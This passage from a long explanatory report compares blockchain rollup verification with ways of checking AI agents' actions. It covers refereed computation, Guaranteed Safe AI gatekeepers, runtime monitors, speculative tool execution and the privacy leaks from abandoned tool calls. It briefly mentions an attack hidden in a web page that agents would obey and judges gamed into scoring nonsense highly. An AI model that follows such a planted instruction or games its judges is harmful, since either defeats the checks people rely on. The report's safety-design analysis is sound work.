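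The next day, a fault in the enclaves stopped new proposals and delayed withdrawals for about 36 hours, according to Pingoru's *Base Mainnet Withdrawal Delay* (2026), which copies Base's status notices. The contract also lets anyone post a root with a ZK proof, but withdrawals still waited for the repair, so this backup was apparently not ready to take over.

The faster path has also had little use. *Introducing Base Beryl* (Base, June 2026) explains that withdrawals rarely finish in one day because the ZK proof costs too much, so Beryl shortened the wait for withdrawals with a single proof. Base argued that this was safe because every root now comes with a proof, and the remaining days are for finding and disabling a faulty prover. It plans to shorten the wait further as its monitoring improves.

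Disabling a prover, like freezing ZKsync, requires someone to notice a problem and have the power to act. Coinbase alone controls the list of enclaves that the contract accepts. Coinbase and Base's security council can together change the contracts immediately, so users have no time to leave before an unwanted change. L2BEAT still classes Base as a Stage 1 optimistic rollup, although Base says it has moved from an optimistic system to a validity one. Both descriptions have some basis, since a root needs a proof to enter the system but can still be disputed afterwards.

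### The debate over leaving fraud proofs

Vitalik Buterin argued in August 2025 that week-long withdrawal waits were "simply far too long for people". Blockworks' *ZK proofs hitting escape velocity* reports that he thought zkVMs were nearly ready for general use. He wanted withdrawals to take about an hour at first. Later, a single proof could verify the proofs of many rollups. The rollups would then share the cost of checking on Ethereum so widely that they could settle in every block.

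Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, disagreed in the same article. He thought full ZK rollups could not yet match optimistic ones on speed, cost or maturity. He said Arbitrum would probably adopt a hybrid, "an optimistic rollup that can be closed out more quickly by ZK proof".

Base's design is close to that description. ZK proofs were still too expensive for most Base withdrawals almost a year after Goldfeder spoke, which supports his argument about cost. His argument about speed is weaker now if Succinct's 12-second figure holds outside its own tests. The flaws that OtterSec, ZKsync and Aztec disclosed support his doubts about maturity, although the 2024 audits of Optimism's fraud proofs also found serious errors. Goldfeder and Succinct both have money at stake, because his company builds an optimistic rollup and Succinct sells proofs.

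Optimism has since chosen Succinct as its first ZK proving partner, starting with OP Mainnet. The Defiant's *Optimism Taps Succinct to Enable Instant Withdrawals* reports that Optimism wants to let large traders move money without an outside bridge, and that it also plans to offer validity proofs to other rollups built with its software. The announcement calls the withdrawals instant but gives no waiting time or cost. It describes a plan, so it is weaker evidence than Base's figures from a system in use.

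Succinct answers doubts about safety partly with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. It says the constraints for all 62 of SP1's core instructions have been verified this way. This should rule out one important kind of error, but it would not by itself have caught the numbers OtterSec found missing from other systems' hashes, or Aztec Connect's settlement code stopping too early, because neither fault was in an instruction.

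Base hopes to eventually rely on ZK proofs alone and finish withdrawals in a couple of minutes. People can't investigate a suspicious root that quickly, so the contract would have to stop a bad withdrawal automatically. Its rule for contradictory proofs could stop it, but only if someone else proved the correct root before the money left.

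## How far the rollup comparison carries over to AI actions

Both kinds of rollup let people trade on results that Ethereum has not yet accepted, but money can't leave the rollup until Ethereum accepts them. Similarly, an AI agent can edit files in a staging area or change a copy of a database while the system holds its emails and payments until a check passes.

However, a mistake inside the system does more harm when an agent makes it. A false state root leaves a rollup's own records intact, but when the shop's agent deletes 300 telephone customers from the live table, staff and other programs read the damaged table. The shop gets the same protection as a rollup only if the agent works on a copy that nobody else uses.

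The seven-day window doesn't carry over either. It allows mainly for blocked challenges, whereas the shop has to allow for the time it takes someone to notice a missing customer, which might be an hour or a month. A week without a challenge is some evidence that a rollup's root is right, because exchanges and traders rerun the transactions anyway. A week without objections to the agent's deletions is weaker evidence that they were right, since perhaps nobody looked at them.

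### What a rollup's check relies on

A rollup needs a rule that gives everyone the same answer, an impartial referee, money held until the check is over, a deposit that a cheater loses, and at least one honest watcher. AI actions usually have only some of these.

| What the check relies on | Rollup withdrawal | Staged file edits | Refund waiting in a batch | Sent email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that gives everyone the same answer | Yes | For tests, but not for what the user wanted | For the amount, but not for whether to close the account | Rarely |
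| An impartial referee | A contract | A test program, for the tests | Accounting software, for the amount | No |
| Value held until the check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A deposit to forfeit | Yes | No | No | No |
| An honest watcher | Anyone who reruns the transactions | The user, if they look | The shop's staff, if they look | Perhaps only the recipient |

The missing rule causes the most trouble. Suppose two reviewers disagree about the deletions and use bisection, as a rollup would, to trace the dispute to the step where the agent decided to identify dormant accounts by last login. They now know exactly what they disagree about, but no machine can run that step to see who is right. Only the shop's owner knows what she meant by "dormant", and she may not have thought about telephone customers until now.

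The owner isn't an impartial referee if money depends on her answer. Suppose the company that supplies the agent puts up a deposit to cover the agent's mistakes. The deposit would pay for damage and give the company a reason to reduce errors, but someone would have to decide each claim, and the owner would gain by saying her instruction had been clear. The deposit also wouldn't deter the agent, which deleted the customer records because it misunderstood the job.

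Holding value back carries over best, because it doesn't require agreement about who is right. The shop can keep a refund in the batch even if it has no good way to check the refund, but then the delay achieves little.

### Proving that the right model ran

Some developers have applied the rollup design directly to AI by treating a model's answer as the result of a computation, which someone might falsify. A blockchain program may need a model's answer, but Ethereum can't run the model. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers would use over 3 billion gas, far more than a block allows, and a language model does many such multiplications for every word.

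Conway, So and colleagues (2024) proposed in *opML* that a server run the model outside Ethereum and post the answer with a stake. Validators rerun the model, and an Ethereum contract settles any disagreement by bisection.

The contract imitates a simple processor with at most 4 gigabytes of memory, but the 7-billion-parameter model used takes up about 26 gigabytes. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.) The dispute therefore has two stages. The two sides first use ordinary fast hardware to find the operation in the network where their results diverge. They then translate that operation into processor instructions and bisect those, loading data only as needed. With this method, someone using a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor could run the model and defend its answer.

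opML also has a remedy for the verifier's dilemma. The server first posts a hash of its answer, so nobody can read the answer from the blockchain. Each validator combines the answer with its own address and hashes the result, and about one time in a thousand the hash falls below a set threshold and the validator has to respond. Only someone who has computed the answer can tell when this happens. A validator that stays silent when it should have responded pays a fine. In Conway and colleagues' example, the fine is $1 and computing an answer costs a tenth of a cent, so a lazy validator loses about as much in fines as it saves, and a slightly larger fine makes checking the better choice. This works because the correct answer is one particular string of text. For a reviewer who judges whether an action was wise, the nearest equivalent is a planted mistake.

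The wait is the main drawback. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) estimates that opML costs about as much as running the model, but says that a typical seven-day window rules out any use that needs immediate settlement. A dispute also requires a record of the whole computation, which could expose the user's prompt. *Fortytwo* (2025) reports that ORA Protocol's AI Oracle, which uses the method, had processed millions of requests without a successful attack, but concludes that the window makes the method unsuitable for most practical applications. *Fortytwo* proposes a rival scheme, which may have influenced that conclusion, and the lack of successful attacks may only mean that the service was not worth attacking.

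An agent wouldn't have to wait a week after every step, because it could keep working inside a closed system while the challenge windows overlapped. But it couldn't send its first email until the window had closed for every model answer that led to it.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the challenge window by sending the same job to two or more computing companies. If the answers match, the client accepts them. If they differ, the client acts as referee. This approach, called refereed delegation, gives the client the right answer if at least one company is honest. For a training job, the companies find the training step where their results diverged, then the operation within it. The client reruns only that operation, using about a hundredth of the computing resources that the whole model needs.

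Two honest companies can still get different answers, because computers round when they add decimals and the order of addition can change the result. In the usual computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers at once, in an order that depends on the hardware, so each company could wrongly suspect the other of cheating. Verde's software keeps the order the same across hardware. This makes a 1-billion-parameter model take 58% longer to run on an A100 processor, and an 8-billion-parameter model 98% longer. On the older and smaller T4, the 1-billion-parameter model takes more than three times as long. Two companies running the larger model this way would therefore use about four times the computing of one ordinary run.

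The software works only when each company runs the model on a single graphics processor, and it supports only 32-bit numbers. Larger models run on many processors, and Arun and colleagues left that case for later work. The guarantee also fails if every company is dishonest, or if all of them rent the same faulty data centre.

A zero-knowledge proof needs no second company and no challenge window, but it takes far more computing. Arun and colleagues put the figure at no less than 10,000 times the computing needed to run the program. Proving one pass through a 125-million-parameter network took over a minute. These figures come from systems published in 2024, and the field has moved quickly. Conway and colleagues had cited about 80 minutes for a network with 1 million parameters, so the later system was up to 10,000 times faster per parameter, though the two tests may have used different hardware.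 According to *Beyond Training*, proofs for the largest models were still far too expensive for commercial use in 2026.

All three methods can catch a company that secretly runs a cheaper model or alters the output, which matters if the shop rents its model from strangers. They check only the computation, so they can't catch the agent's mistake about the telephone customers. If the shop sends the job to two honest companies, the fixed order of additions makes the second repeat the first one's mistake. The methods also can't catch an attack hidden in a web page that the agent reads, because the page is part of the input and every honest company follows the planted instruction in the same way.

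Checking the quality of the answer instead means that no exact rule decides whether it passes. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* describes Proof of Quality, a method that combines judges' scores of the result. It warns that people can optimise against a fixed judge until it gives nonsense high scores.

The number of honest checkers a system needs also changes when they have to judge quality. Conway and colleagues consider ten validators, each with a 50% chance of being dishonest. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest, which is enough for opML because the referee can confirm that an honest validator's objection is right. By their formula, a system that relied on a majority would be safe about 62% of the time. When checkers judge whether an action was acceptable, no referee can confirm an objection in this way, so the system has to count votes or let any one checker block the action. If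 any one can block it, a single careless checker could stop good work.

The 99.9% also assumes that the validators fail independently, which ten copies of one model would not do.

### When the rules accept a theft

In April 2026, the rollup Arbitrum had to deal with stolen money that, under the rollup's own rules, belonged to the thief. Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ETH that its owners have locked up to earn rewards. A bridge that moved rsETH between blockchains relied on a single verifier to confirm that each transfer was backed by real assets. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, attackers got the verifier to approve a false message on 18 April and obtained 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million. They used the tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million in real assets. About 30,766 ETH of the proceeds,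 worth $71 million, ended up on Arbitrum.

Arbitrum's fraud proofs did not help, because once the ETH was on the rollup, the thief moved it with valid signatures, and the state root that recorded his balance was correct. Anyone who challenged the root would have lost the dispute and their bond. A longer challenge window would not have helped either, since the window gives people time to find errors in the computation and there were none.

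Arbitrum's security council took back the stolen ETH by temporarily changing the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to the rollup. Nine of the council's 12 members have to sign such an action. The council added a function that let it send a transaction as if from the thief's address, used it to move the ETH to a frozen address, and then restored the contract, all within one Ethereum transaction. Arbitrum's governance must make a further decision before the money can be released.

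Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. US Eastern time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported it 23 hours before that. The council probably acted late on 20 April in New York, which was already 21 April in universal time. The freeze therefore came about two days after the theft and covered about a quarter of the stolen value. By the end of April, a relief fund backed by other cryptocurrency organisations had raised over $300 million, so the victims' best hope was compensation paid largely by people who had not caused the loss.

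The shop is in a similar position after the agent's deletions. Every command was valid and the agent's account had permission to run it, so the deletions would pass a check on the computation. The shop needs someone who can override the result, such as an administrator who can restore the rows from a backup. Her authority covers only the shop's own systems, as the council's covered only Arbitrum, so she can't reverse a refund that a customer has already received.

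Such authority has its own dangers. Most people who replied to Arbitrum's announcement approved of the freeze, but several asked who may request one and what would stop the council from ordering one in a less clear case. One reply pointed out that the temporary function could have been used to impersonate any address. Travers Smith warns that a council might trace stolen money to the wrong person and take an innocent owner's funds, which would be a false rejection with large consequences.

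Attackers can also target the emergency powers themselves. Less than three weeks before the Kelp theft, thieves posing as a trading firm met contributors to Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, and eventually obtained approvals that its security council had signed in advance. Travers Smith compares the approvals to a blank cheque. The thieves used them to take about $285 million in 12 minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene as Arbitrum's council did. A company that gives an administrator or a monitoring program the power to reverse an agent's work should therefore keep that power away from the agent and not let anyone approve its use in advance without knowing what the approval covers.

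Even a theft on Ethereum itself has been reversed. In 2016, after a thief drained about 3.6 million ETH from an investment fund called The DAO, most users moved to a version of the ledger that took the money back. Those who objected kept the old version, so the two have been separate currencies ever since.

### A gate that demands a proof

Kelp's attackers succeeded because no rule a contract could apply distinguished stolen money from other money. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing such distinctions in mathematics, so that a machine can check whether an AI's action is acceptable before the AI takes it.

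Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design with three parts. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions would do and how uncertain that description is. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier tries to prove that the action meets the specification, or at least to find a reliable upper limit on the chance of harm. The AI can't affect the world until the verifier has approved its output. This upfront check resembles a validity rollup in that the proof may be hard to find but is easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a mathematical proof, however complicated the program that found it.

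For the shop, the specification could say that no command may remove a customer who has ordered in the past year. The world model would describe the database and what a deletion does to it. The verifier would find telephone customers among the 4,000 rows and reject the command. But if the shop keeps telephone orders in a separate system that the world model leaves out, the verifier can produce a valid proof that the deletion is safe, and the 300 customers would still be lost.

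Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how such errors build up. If the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. This is a reason to prove short stretches of work safe and check again before continuing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

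They also suggest monitoring the AI while it runs, for signs that the world model is wrong. If the monitor finds any, a simpler backup system takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. So even a design that relies on proofs made in advance includes a later check, and the system needs a safe state to return to when that check finds a problem.

How far the method extends depends on what people can specify. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from no specification to one that covers everything people might want in every situation. Engineers already write specifications near the middle of that scale, such as a rule that a robot must not hit anything. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. One of the paper's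 more promising examples is a DNA-making machine that would refuse any sequence unless the verifier could show that the risk of harmful use was below a set limit. Checking first is easy to justify here because nobody can easily recall a pathogen once it has spread.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the method only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson points to practical limits that engineers have known about for decades, and urges extreme scepticism towards claims that strong guarantees against major AI threats are possible in the near term.

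Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and others can challenge them. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world, so an accurate enough model must be possible. The first reply is sound, but an explicit assumption helps only if someone reads it and knows about the telephone customers. The second has little bearing on ordinary mistakes, since the shop's agent did its damage without predicting anything well.

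In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, one critic called it "risible" to claim that people could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, but thought run-time monitoring was an excellent idea. Another asked how anyone would model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI would not manipulate people. Proving that an email is safe raises the same problem, because its effect depends on how the reader takes it.

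The largest attempt to build such a gate has since changed course. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed. ARIA's *Funded projects* says that the programme's success would depend on showing that the "gatekeeper" works in a safety-critical field, such as running an energy network. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a funding round for teams to develop the AI part because he expected to choose none of the applicants. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway.

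Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme was moving £18 million into tools for proving software correct. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has dropped a planned second phase of projects on physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than open access, but companies made such models openly available sooner than it expected.

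ARIA changed its plans before fully testing the gatekeeper, so these decisions don't show that it failed. But the idea still hasn't been demonstrated on the open-ended work that agents now do. The programme is concentrating on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's preferred first test was a firewall, software that controls which network traffic gets through. A firewall's job is much easier to state exactly than an office assistant's. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, people will need to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions, which Hatfield-Dodds considered the difficult part.

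The shop could benefit from the idea without a full world model. Its database could refuse to delete any customer with an order in the past year, whoever sends the command. This rule would have saved the 300 accounts if someone had thought of it beforehand and the database had included the telephone orders.

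## Experiments: speculative execution in processors and AI agents

For most AI actions, nobody has written a rule like the one that would protect the shop's recent customers. A system that runs work early only to save time can follow an easier rule, which is to keep the early result if waiting would have produced the same one and otherwise throw it away. Processors have worked like this for decades, and several research groups have built AI agents that do the same.

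### How a processor runs ahead

A processor can carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one number from main memory. Suppose a program pays a refund if a customer's balance is above zero and otherwise prints a reminder. Programmers call this fork a branch, and the instructions that come next depend on the balance. In speculative execution, while the balance is still being fetched, the processor predicts the outcome from how the same branch went in the past and starts on the instructions that would follow.

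The processor keeps the results in temporary storage, where they can't change the program's official data. When the balance arrives, the processor compares the real outcome with the predicted one. If they match, it makes the results permanent, and the program has avoided the wait. Otherwise it discards the results and starts on the other set of instructions. Modern processors predict well over nine branches in ten correctly, so they lose much less time to wrong predictions than they would by waiting at every branch.

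Processors also run instructions out of order, starting each one as soon as its inputs are ready, but they make the results permanent in the program's order. Engineers call this in-order commit. Suppose the fifth instruction has finished while the second is still waiting for data. If the second then fails, perhaps because it divides by zero, the processor can stop with only the first instruction's result made permanent. If the fifth had already committed, the program would have stopped in a state that running the instructions one at a time could not produce.

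### What discarded work can leave behind

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on speculative execution that affected most modern processors. The attacks use the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. When a processor discards a wrong guess, it restores the program's state, but the data the discarded instructions loaded stays in the cache. This had seemed harmless because the cache affects how fast a program runs, not what it calculates.

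Suppose a program holds a list of 100 items and checks that a requested position is on the list before reading it. An attacker sends many valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass. He then asks for position 5,000, which is outside the list and holds part of a password. The processor predicts a pass, reads the secret, and loads other data from a location that depends on the secret's value. When the check fails, the processor discards the work, but the loaded data stays in the cache. The attacker can then time how long each possible location takes to load and work out the secret from the one that loads quickly.

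The check worked, and the program never handed over the password. The processor also restored everything its designers counted as state, which did not include the cache. The undo therefore did not meet one of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for a true rollback, that no outsider has seen the changed state. Software makers responded partly by adding instructions that make the processor wait at sensitive checks, which gives up the time saved by guessing.

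### Guessing an agent's next step

AI agents also spend much of their time waiting, because when an agent calls a tool, such as a search engine or a test program, the model can't choose its next step until the result comes back. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used a fast model to guess the result of a slow step so that the next step could start early.

One experiment tested speculative execution on chess games between two copies of GPT-5. While White's model chooses a move, a faster version of the same model predicts White's three likeliest moves, and Black's model starts working out a reply to each. If White plays one of those moves, Black's reply is already under way, and the system drops the other replies. Otherwise, Black starts again. Over five runs of 30 moves, one of the three predictions was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time on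 average.

Ye and colleagues also calculated the most time this method can save. If *p* is the chance that at least one guess is right, the saving in a long task is at most *p*/(1 + *p*). For the chess games that is about 35%, and the measured saving was lower partly because the guesses take time to make. Even perfect guesses would save only half the time, because the system guesses one step ahead. After a correct guess the next step is already running, so there is no wait in which to guess again.

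In a second test, the fast model predicted what a simulated shopper would ask for and which database calls would answer it. It got 22% to 38% of the calls right. A guess took two or three seconds, while a customer needs about 30 seconds to type a message, so a correct guess could make the reply feel immediate. In a test with Wikipedia searches, the model predicted the next search correctly up to 46% of the time when given three tries. These two tests measured how often the guesses were right, not the time saved.

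Ye and colleagues call the method lossless, meaning the outcome is the same as if the agent had waited. This is plausible in chess, where an unused analysis of a position changes nothing. For other tasks, it depends on their assumption that unused calls have no visible effect on the outside world or that the system can undo them. They say web searches and email lookups usually meet this condition. They did not count how often the system kept a result it should have rejected.

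One of their experiments lets the early action take effect. Once a second, a fast model adjusts a Linux setting that controls how programs share the processor, while a slower model takes 10 to 15 seconds to choose a setting that replaces the fast model's. Together they found the best setting in 10 to 15 seconds, while the slow model alone took about 200. The system needs no copy or comparison because a bad setting only slows the machine briefly before the next one replaces it, but the same approach would be reckless with the shop's refunds.

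### Running the guess in a sealed copy

A coding agent's tools change files, so a wrong guess could damage the project. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs each guessed action in a fork, a separate copy of the agent's working environment. The copy shares the original files until something changes them, so it takes little time to make.

Few tool calls were worth guessing in 1,921 recorded sessions, because the 17% that lasted at least a second accounted for 97% of the time spent in tools. Starting a slow call several steps early shortens the wait more, but guessing the whole chain of steps leading to it rarely succeeds. The chance of getting every step right was 20.9% for one step, 2.4% for three and 1.2% for five.

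AOSpec therefore guesses only the slow call and ignores the steps in between. If an agent is likely to run a ten-minute test soon, AOSpec starts the test in a fork while the agent reads a few more files. When the agent requests the test, AOSpec checks that the command matches its guess and that the files are the same as when the fork started. The second check is quick because each version of the files has its own hash. If both checks pass, the agent gets the finished result. If the agent edited a file in the meantime, AOSpec discards the fork and runs the test normally.

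AOSpec also uses a small model to guess what a tool will print, and the agent's main model continues from that guess while the tool is still running. AOSpec keeps the continuation only if the real output matches the guess byte for byte.

Chen and colleagues tested AOSpec by replaying recorded sessions from nine agent set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks. Average time fell by 11.8% when the main model took 20 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or part of one), and by 32.5% when it took one millisecond. The reduction is larger with a faster model because tools then take up more of the total time. At 10 milliseconds per token, AOSpec cut the median time by 10.7% and the 99th-percentile time by 42.8%, since the slowest sessions contain the longest tool calls.

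Replaying recordings makes the speed comparison fair because every method gets the same steps, but it can't show what would happen if the system gave a live agent a wrong result. Chen and colleagues don't report an audit for such errors, and they compare only the file system. A program that reads the clock or a web page can give a different answer even when all the files match. Their claim that the method is lossless therefore holds only if the system excludes those calls.

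### Committing an agent's actions in order

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) borrows more of the processor's design. It is named after Robert Tomasulo, who in 1967 published a method for running instructions out of order. One small model guesses the agent's next action and another guesses its result, so that the system can guess the action after it. Each guessed action runs in its own sealed copy, and the system records which files the action read and changed.

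An action may finish early, but the agent sees its result only when the system has committed every step before it. The system first checks four things:

1. The agent has asked for exactly this action.
2. Everything the action read is still current, including any file that it looked for and did not find.
3. The recorded output is complete and in the expected form.
4. The system can still apply the action's changes correctly.

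In one example, an agent is building a copy of the chat program Slack. The system runs a syntax check on a file early, and then the agent edits that file. When the check's turn comes, the file's version no longer matches, so the system discards the result and runs the check again. An edit to an unrelated file would not have invalidated the result. A running server uses the old code until it restarts, so the system prepares copies for tests of that server but doesn't start them until the restart is complete.

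Some actions never run early, including network messages, irreversible actions, and actions whose inputs the system can't trace. Guessed edits don't run early either, because their content depends on what the agent has read.

Yu and colleagues ran live agents on three sets of programming tasks. Agents finished 1.31 times as fast on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involves repairing real software, and 1.35 times as fast on 28 Terminal-Bench tasks. The average speedup was 1.27 times on 18 SWE-Marathon tasks, which can take many hours. The work therefore took 21% to 26% less time. Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks hit a six-hour limit, so their speedups compare the time taken to reach the same amount of progress.

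A few tasks with large speedups raise the SWE-Marathon average. The largest speedup was 2.07 times, but half of the 18 tasks ran less than 1.1 times as fast. An agent that spends 12% of its time waiting for tools can speed up by at most 1.14 times, even if the system removes all of that waiting. Guessing actions also takes almost as much GPU time as running the agent's own model, and the copies use 56% more CPU time. The system kept only 42% of the guessed actions it ran.

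### How often the comparison was wrong

Yu and colleagues looked for false accepts, which are early results that the system kept even though waiting would have produced different ones. They sampled one in ten calls from the SWE-Marathon runs and found none in 4,010 records. File reads and writes always passed the checks. About 1% of read-only commands and 2% of tests failed the checks, and the system ran those again.

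The audit found no errors in 4,010 cases, so the true error rate is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a session that kept 1,000 early results would have about an even chance of containing at least one error. The true rate may be much lower, but an agent that works for days would need a larger audit.

Yu and colleagues also planted 20 faults, including stale files, outputs that depended on the clock, and a network message hidden inside a tool. The system caught or avoided all 20. Agents solved 41.7% of the SWE-bench tasks both with and without early execution, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. These are good results, although the developers tested their own system and chose the faults themselves. Planted faults can't test for dependencies that nobody has thought of, like the one in processors that Spectre exploited.

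The comparison is also not quite exact. Two runs of the same test rarely take the same time or use the same temporary file names, so the system drops those details before comparing and keeps the ones that usually matter, such as which tests failed. Somebody has to choose what to drop for each kind of tool, and the right choice depends on the task. An agent fixing a bug can ignore a test's running time, but an agent trying to make the program faster needs it.

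If the comparison covers everything that matters and no effect escapes the copy, deferring the check wastes only computing time. The agent ends up where it would have been if it had waited, and nobody outside sees the discarded work. Other developers use the same design to speed up training. *BunshinRL* (2026) describes a system that guesses tool calls from earlier training runs and uses a result only when the actual call matches the guess and the data it relied on is still valid.

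### A correct guess can still be a mistake

Like a rollup's check, this comparison doesn't show whether an action was a good idea. If the shop's agent is about to delete the telephone customers by mistake and the small model guesses the command, the system runs the deletion in a sealed copy, finds that everything matches, and commits it slightly sooner than it would have without speculation.

The comparison shows only that the agent would have done the same thing if it had waited. The equal scores on SWE-bench illustrate this, since early execution preserved the agents' failures as well as their successes. Agreement between the two models isn't an independent check either, because Yu and colleagues trained the guessing model on recordings of other agents, and retrained it to imitate the new main model when they switched main models. A better guesser will also predict the agent's mistakes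 more accurately.

Running an action early can be unsafe even when the system is confident in its guess. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated streams of 400 tool calls in *SPECMEM*, where the system guessed each call from the user's last use of the same tool. For example, if a customer paid Anna yesterday and wants to pay Ben today, the system guesses another payment to Anna. About 45% of the calls used tools with irreversible effects, such as moving money or deleting data.

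When the system ran every guess at once, it took 124 wrong irreversible actions per stream. Running only the guesses that closely matched the new request reduced this to 40. In separate tests on real requests, some wrong guesses scored 0.9995 out of 1 for similarity, because a request to pay Ben looks very much like a request to pay Anna. When the system held every irreversible call until the agent had confirmed it, it took no wrong irreversible actions, which follows from the rule itself, but it delayed about 41 correct calls per stream.

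This protection depends on someone labelling each tool correctly, and Waghmare and Sufi's review showed how often people disagree about the labels. Song and colleagues also let calls run early if a later action can compensate for them, which would allow an agent to issue a refund based on a wrong guess. They are stricter about idempotent actions, which change nothing further when repeated and which Ye and colleagues allow to run early. Deleting a file is idempotent, but if the guess was wrong, the file is still gone.

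A sealed copy is a good place to check whether an action is acceptable. The deletion has already run in the copy by the time the agent asks for it, so a checker could look at which customers are missing while the agent is still thinking, which might add little delay. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that seeing an action's effects greatly reduces false rejections. Speculative Actions, AOSpec and TomasuLLM don't include this check because they are designed to reproduce what the agent would have done.

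### Reads that nobody can take back

Many designs treat reads as safe to run early, assuming that a discarded read changes nothing. But an agent that reads from an outside service has to send it a request, which the service can keep. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. To save time, the agent searches for tenant law and also guesses at what else it might need, searching for available apartments, eviction law and loan rates. The answer uses only the search on tenant law, but the companies that received the other requests now have records suggesting that the user may face eviction and need a loan, neither of which she said.

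They call these abandoned requests ghost tool calls and compare them with Spectre, because in both cases someone can observe work that the system discarded. The agent can delete its own copy of the results but not another company's logs. A request to an outside service is therefore an output, and the output commit rule from crash recovery applies to it as it does to a payment.

A request can reveal information through its destination as well as its text. A search sent to a hospital's cancer database reveals the subject even if the query is empty. Some reads also change the record they consult. If the shop's agent guesses that it will need a customer's credit report and requests one, the request may stay on her file, where other lenders can see it. A shared cache can also leak information, much as in Spectre. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on nine tasks. An attacker given the list of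 possible topics and hand-made tests for each used the cache to identify the topic an agent had looked up in every task, but an attacker that had to work out its own tests failed each time.

To measure the disclosure, the researchers wrote 30 tasks, each with a hidden sensitive topic, and fixed in advance the calls that the agent would end up using. They then added the guessed calls and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify the topic from what the outside services would see.

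| What the system did with guessed calls | Topic identified |
|---|---|
| Made no guesses | 44% |
| Sent every guess | 97% |
| Sent guesses only to read-only tools | 97% |
| Sent guesses only to tools on an approved list | 97% |
| Sent every guess and cleaned up the records afterwards | 97% |
| Replaced revealing words before sending | 53% |
| Sent guesses to an internal substitute | 42% |

Limiting guesses to read-only tools didn't reduce the disclosure, because searches and lookups themselves reveal what a user wants. Cleaning up afterwards didn't help either, because the services had already received the requests. Only changes made before the request left the system reduced the disclosure.

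The size of the effect varies. When a live model planned the tasks, the observer identified the topic 49% of the time if the system sent every guess and 4% of the time if it replaced the revealing words. In a larger test with 150 possible topics, the figures were about 10% and 3%. All of these tasks are artificial, and a real company might never examine its logs for this purpose, but the results ranked in the same order with different observers and with a real search engine.

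The time saved was small by comparison. Sending guessed calls early cut the typical delay by 5.4% with one search tool, and by 12.3% when the agent made at least three calls at once. Between 82% and 89% of the guessed calls went unused, so most of the information the services received did not help the user. Protecting the requests had little effect on the answers, which another model scored between 0.77 and 0.83 out of 1 however the system handled its guesses.

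Guesses can also expose one user's information to another. Song and colleagues found that when all users shared one store of past calls, between 14% and 68% of the guesses made for a user came from someone else's history. If the system sent such a guess to an outside service, the guess could include another customer's details. Keeping a separate store for each user removed the problem and made the guesses only slightly less accurate.

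Holding back only the sensitive requests is difficult because the system has to recognise them. The automatic labeller in Mohammadi and colleagues' prototype scored 0.10 out of 1 against a stronger model's labels when judging how sensitive a request's contents were. A simpler rule is to hold every guessed request to an outside service until the agent chooses it. The agent can still run ahead in its own sealed copy of files and databases, where a wrong guess reaches nobody.

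## Experiments: agent runtimes that hold back or undo effects

Actions that an agent chose are harder to discard than a speculative system's wrong guesses, because the agent's later steps build on them. The runtime, the software that carries out the agent's actions, has to decide when each effect becomes permanent and what to do about earlier effects if a later step fails. Researchers have built several runtimes for this since 2024 and have published test results for the newer ones.

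### Undo commands written by the model

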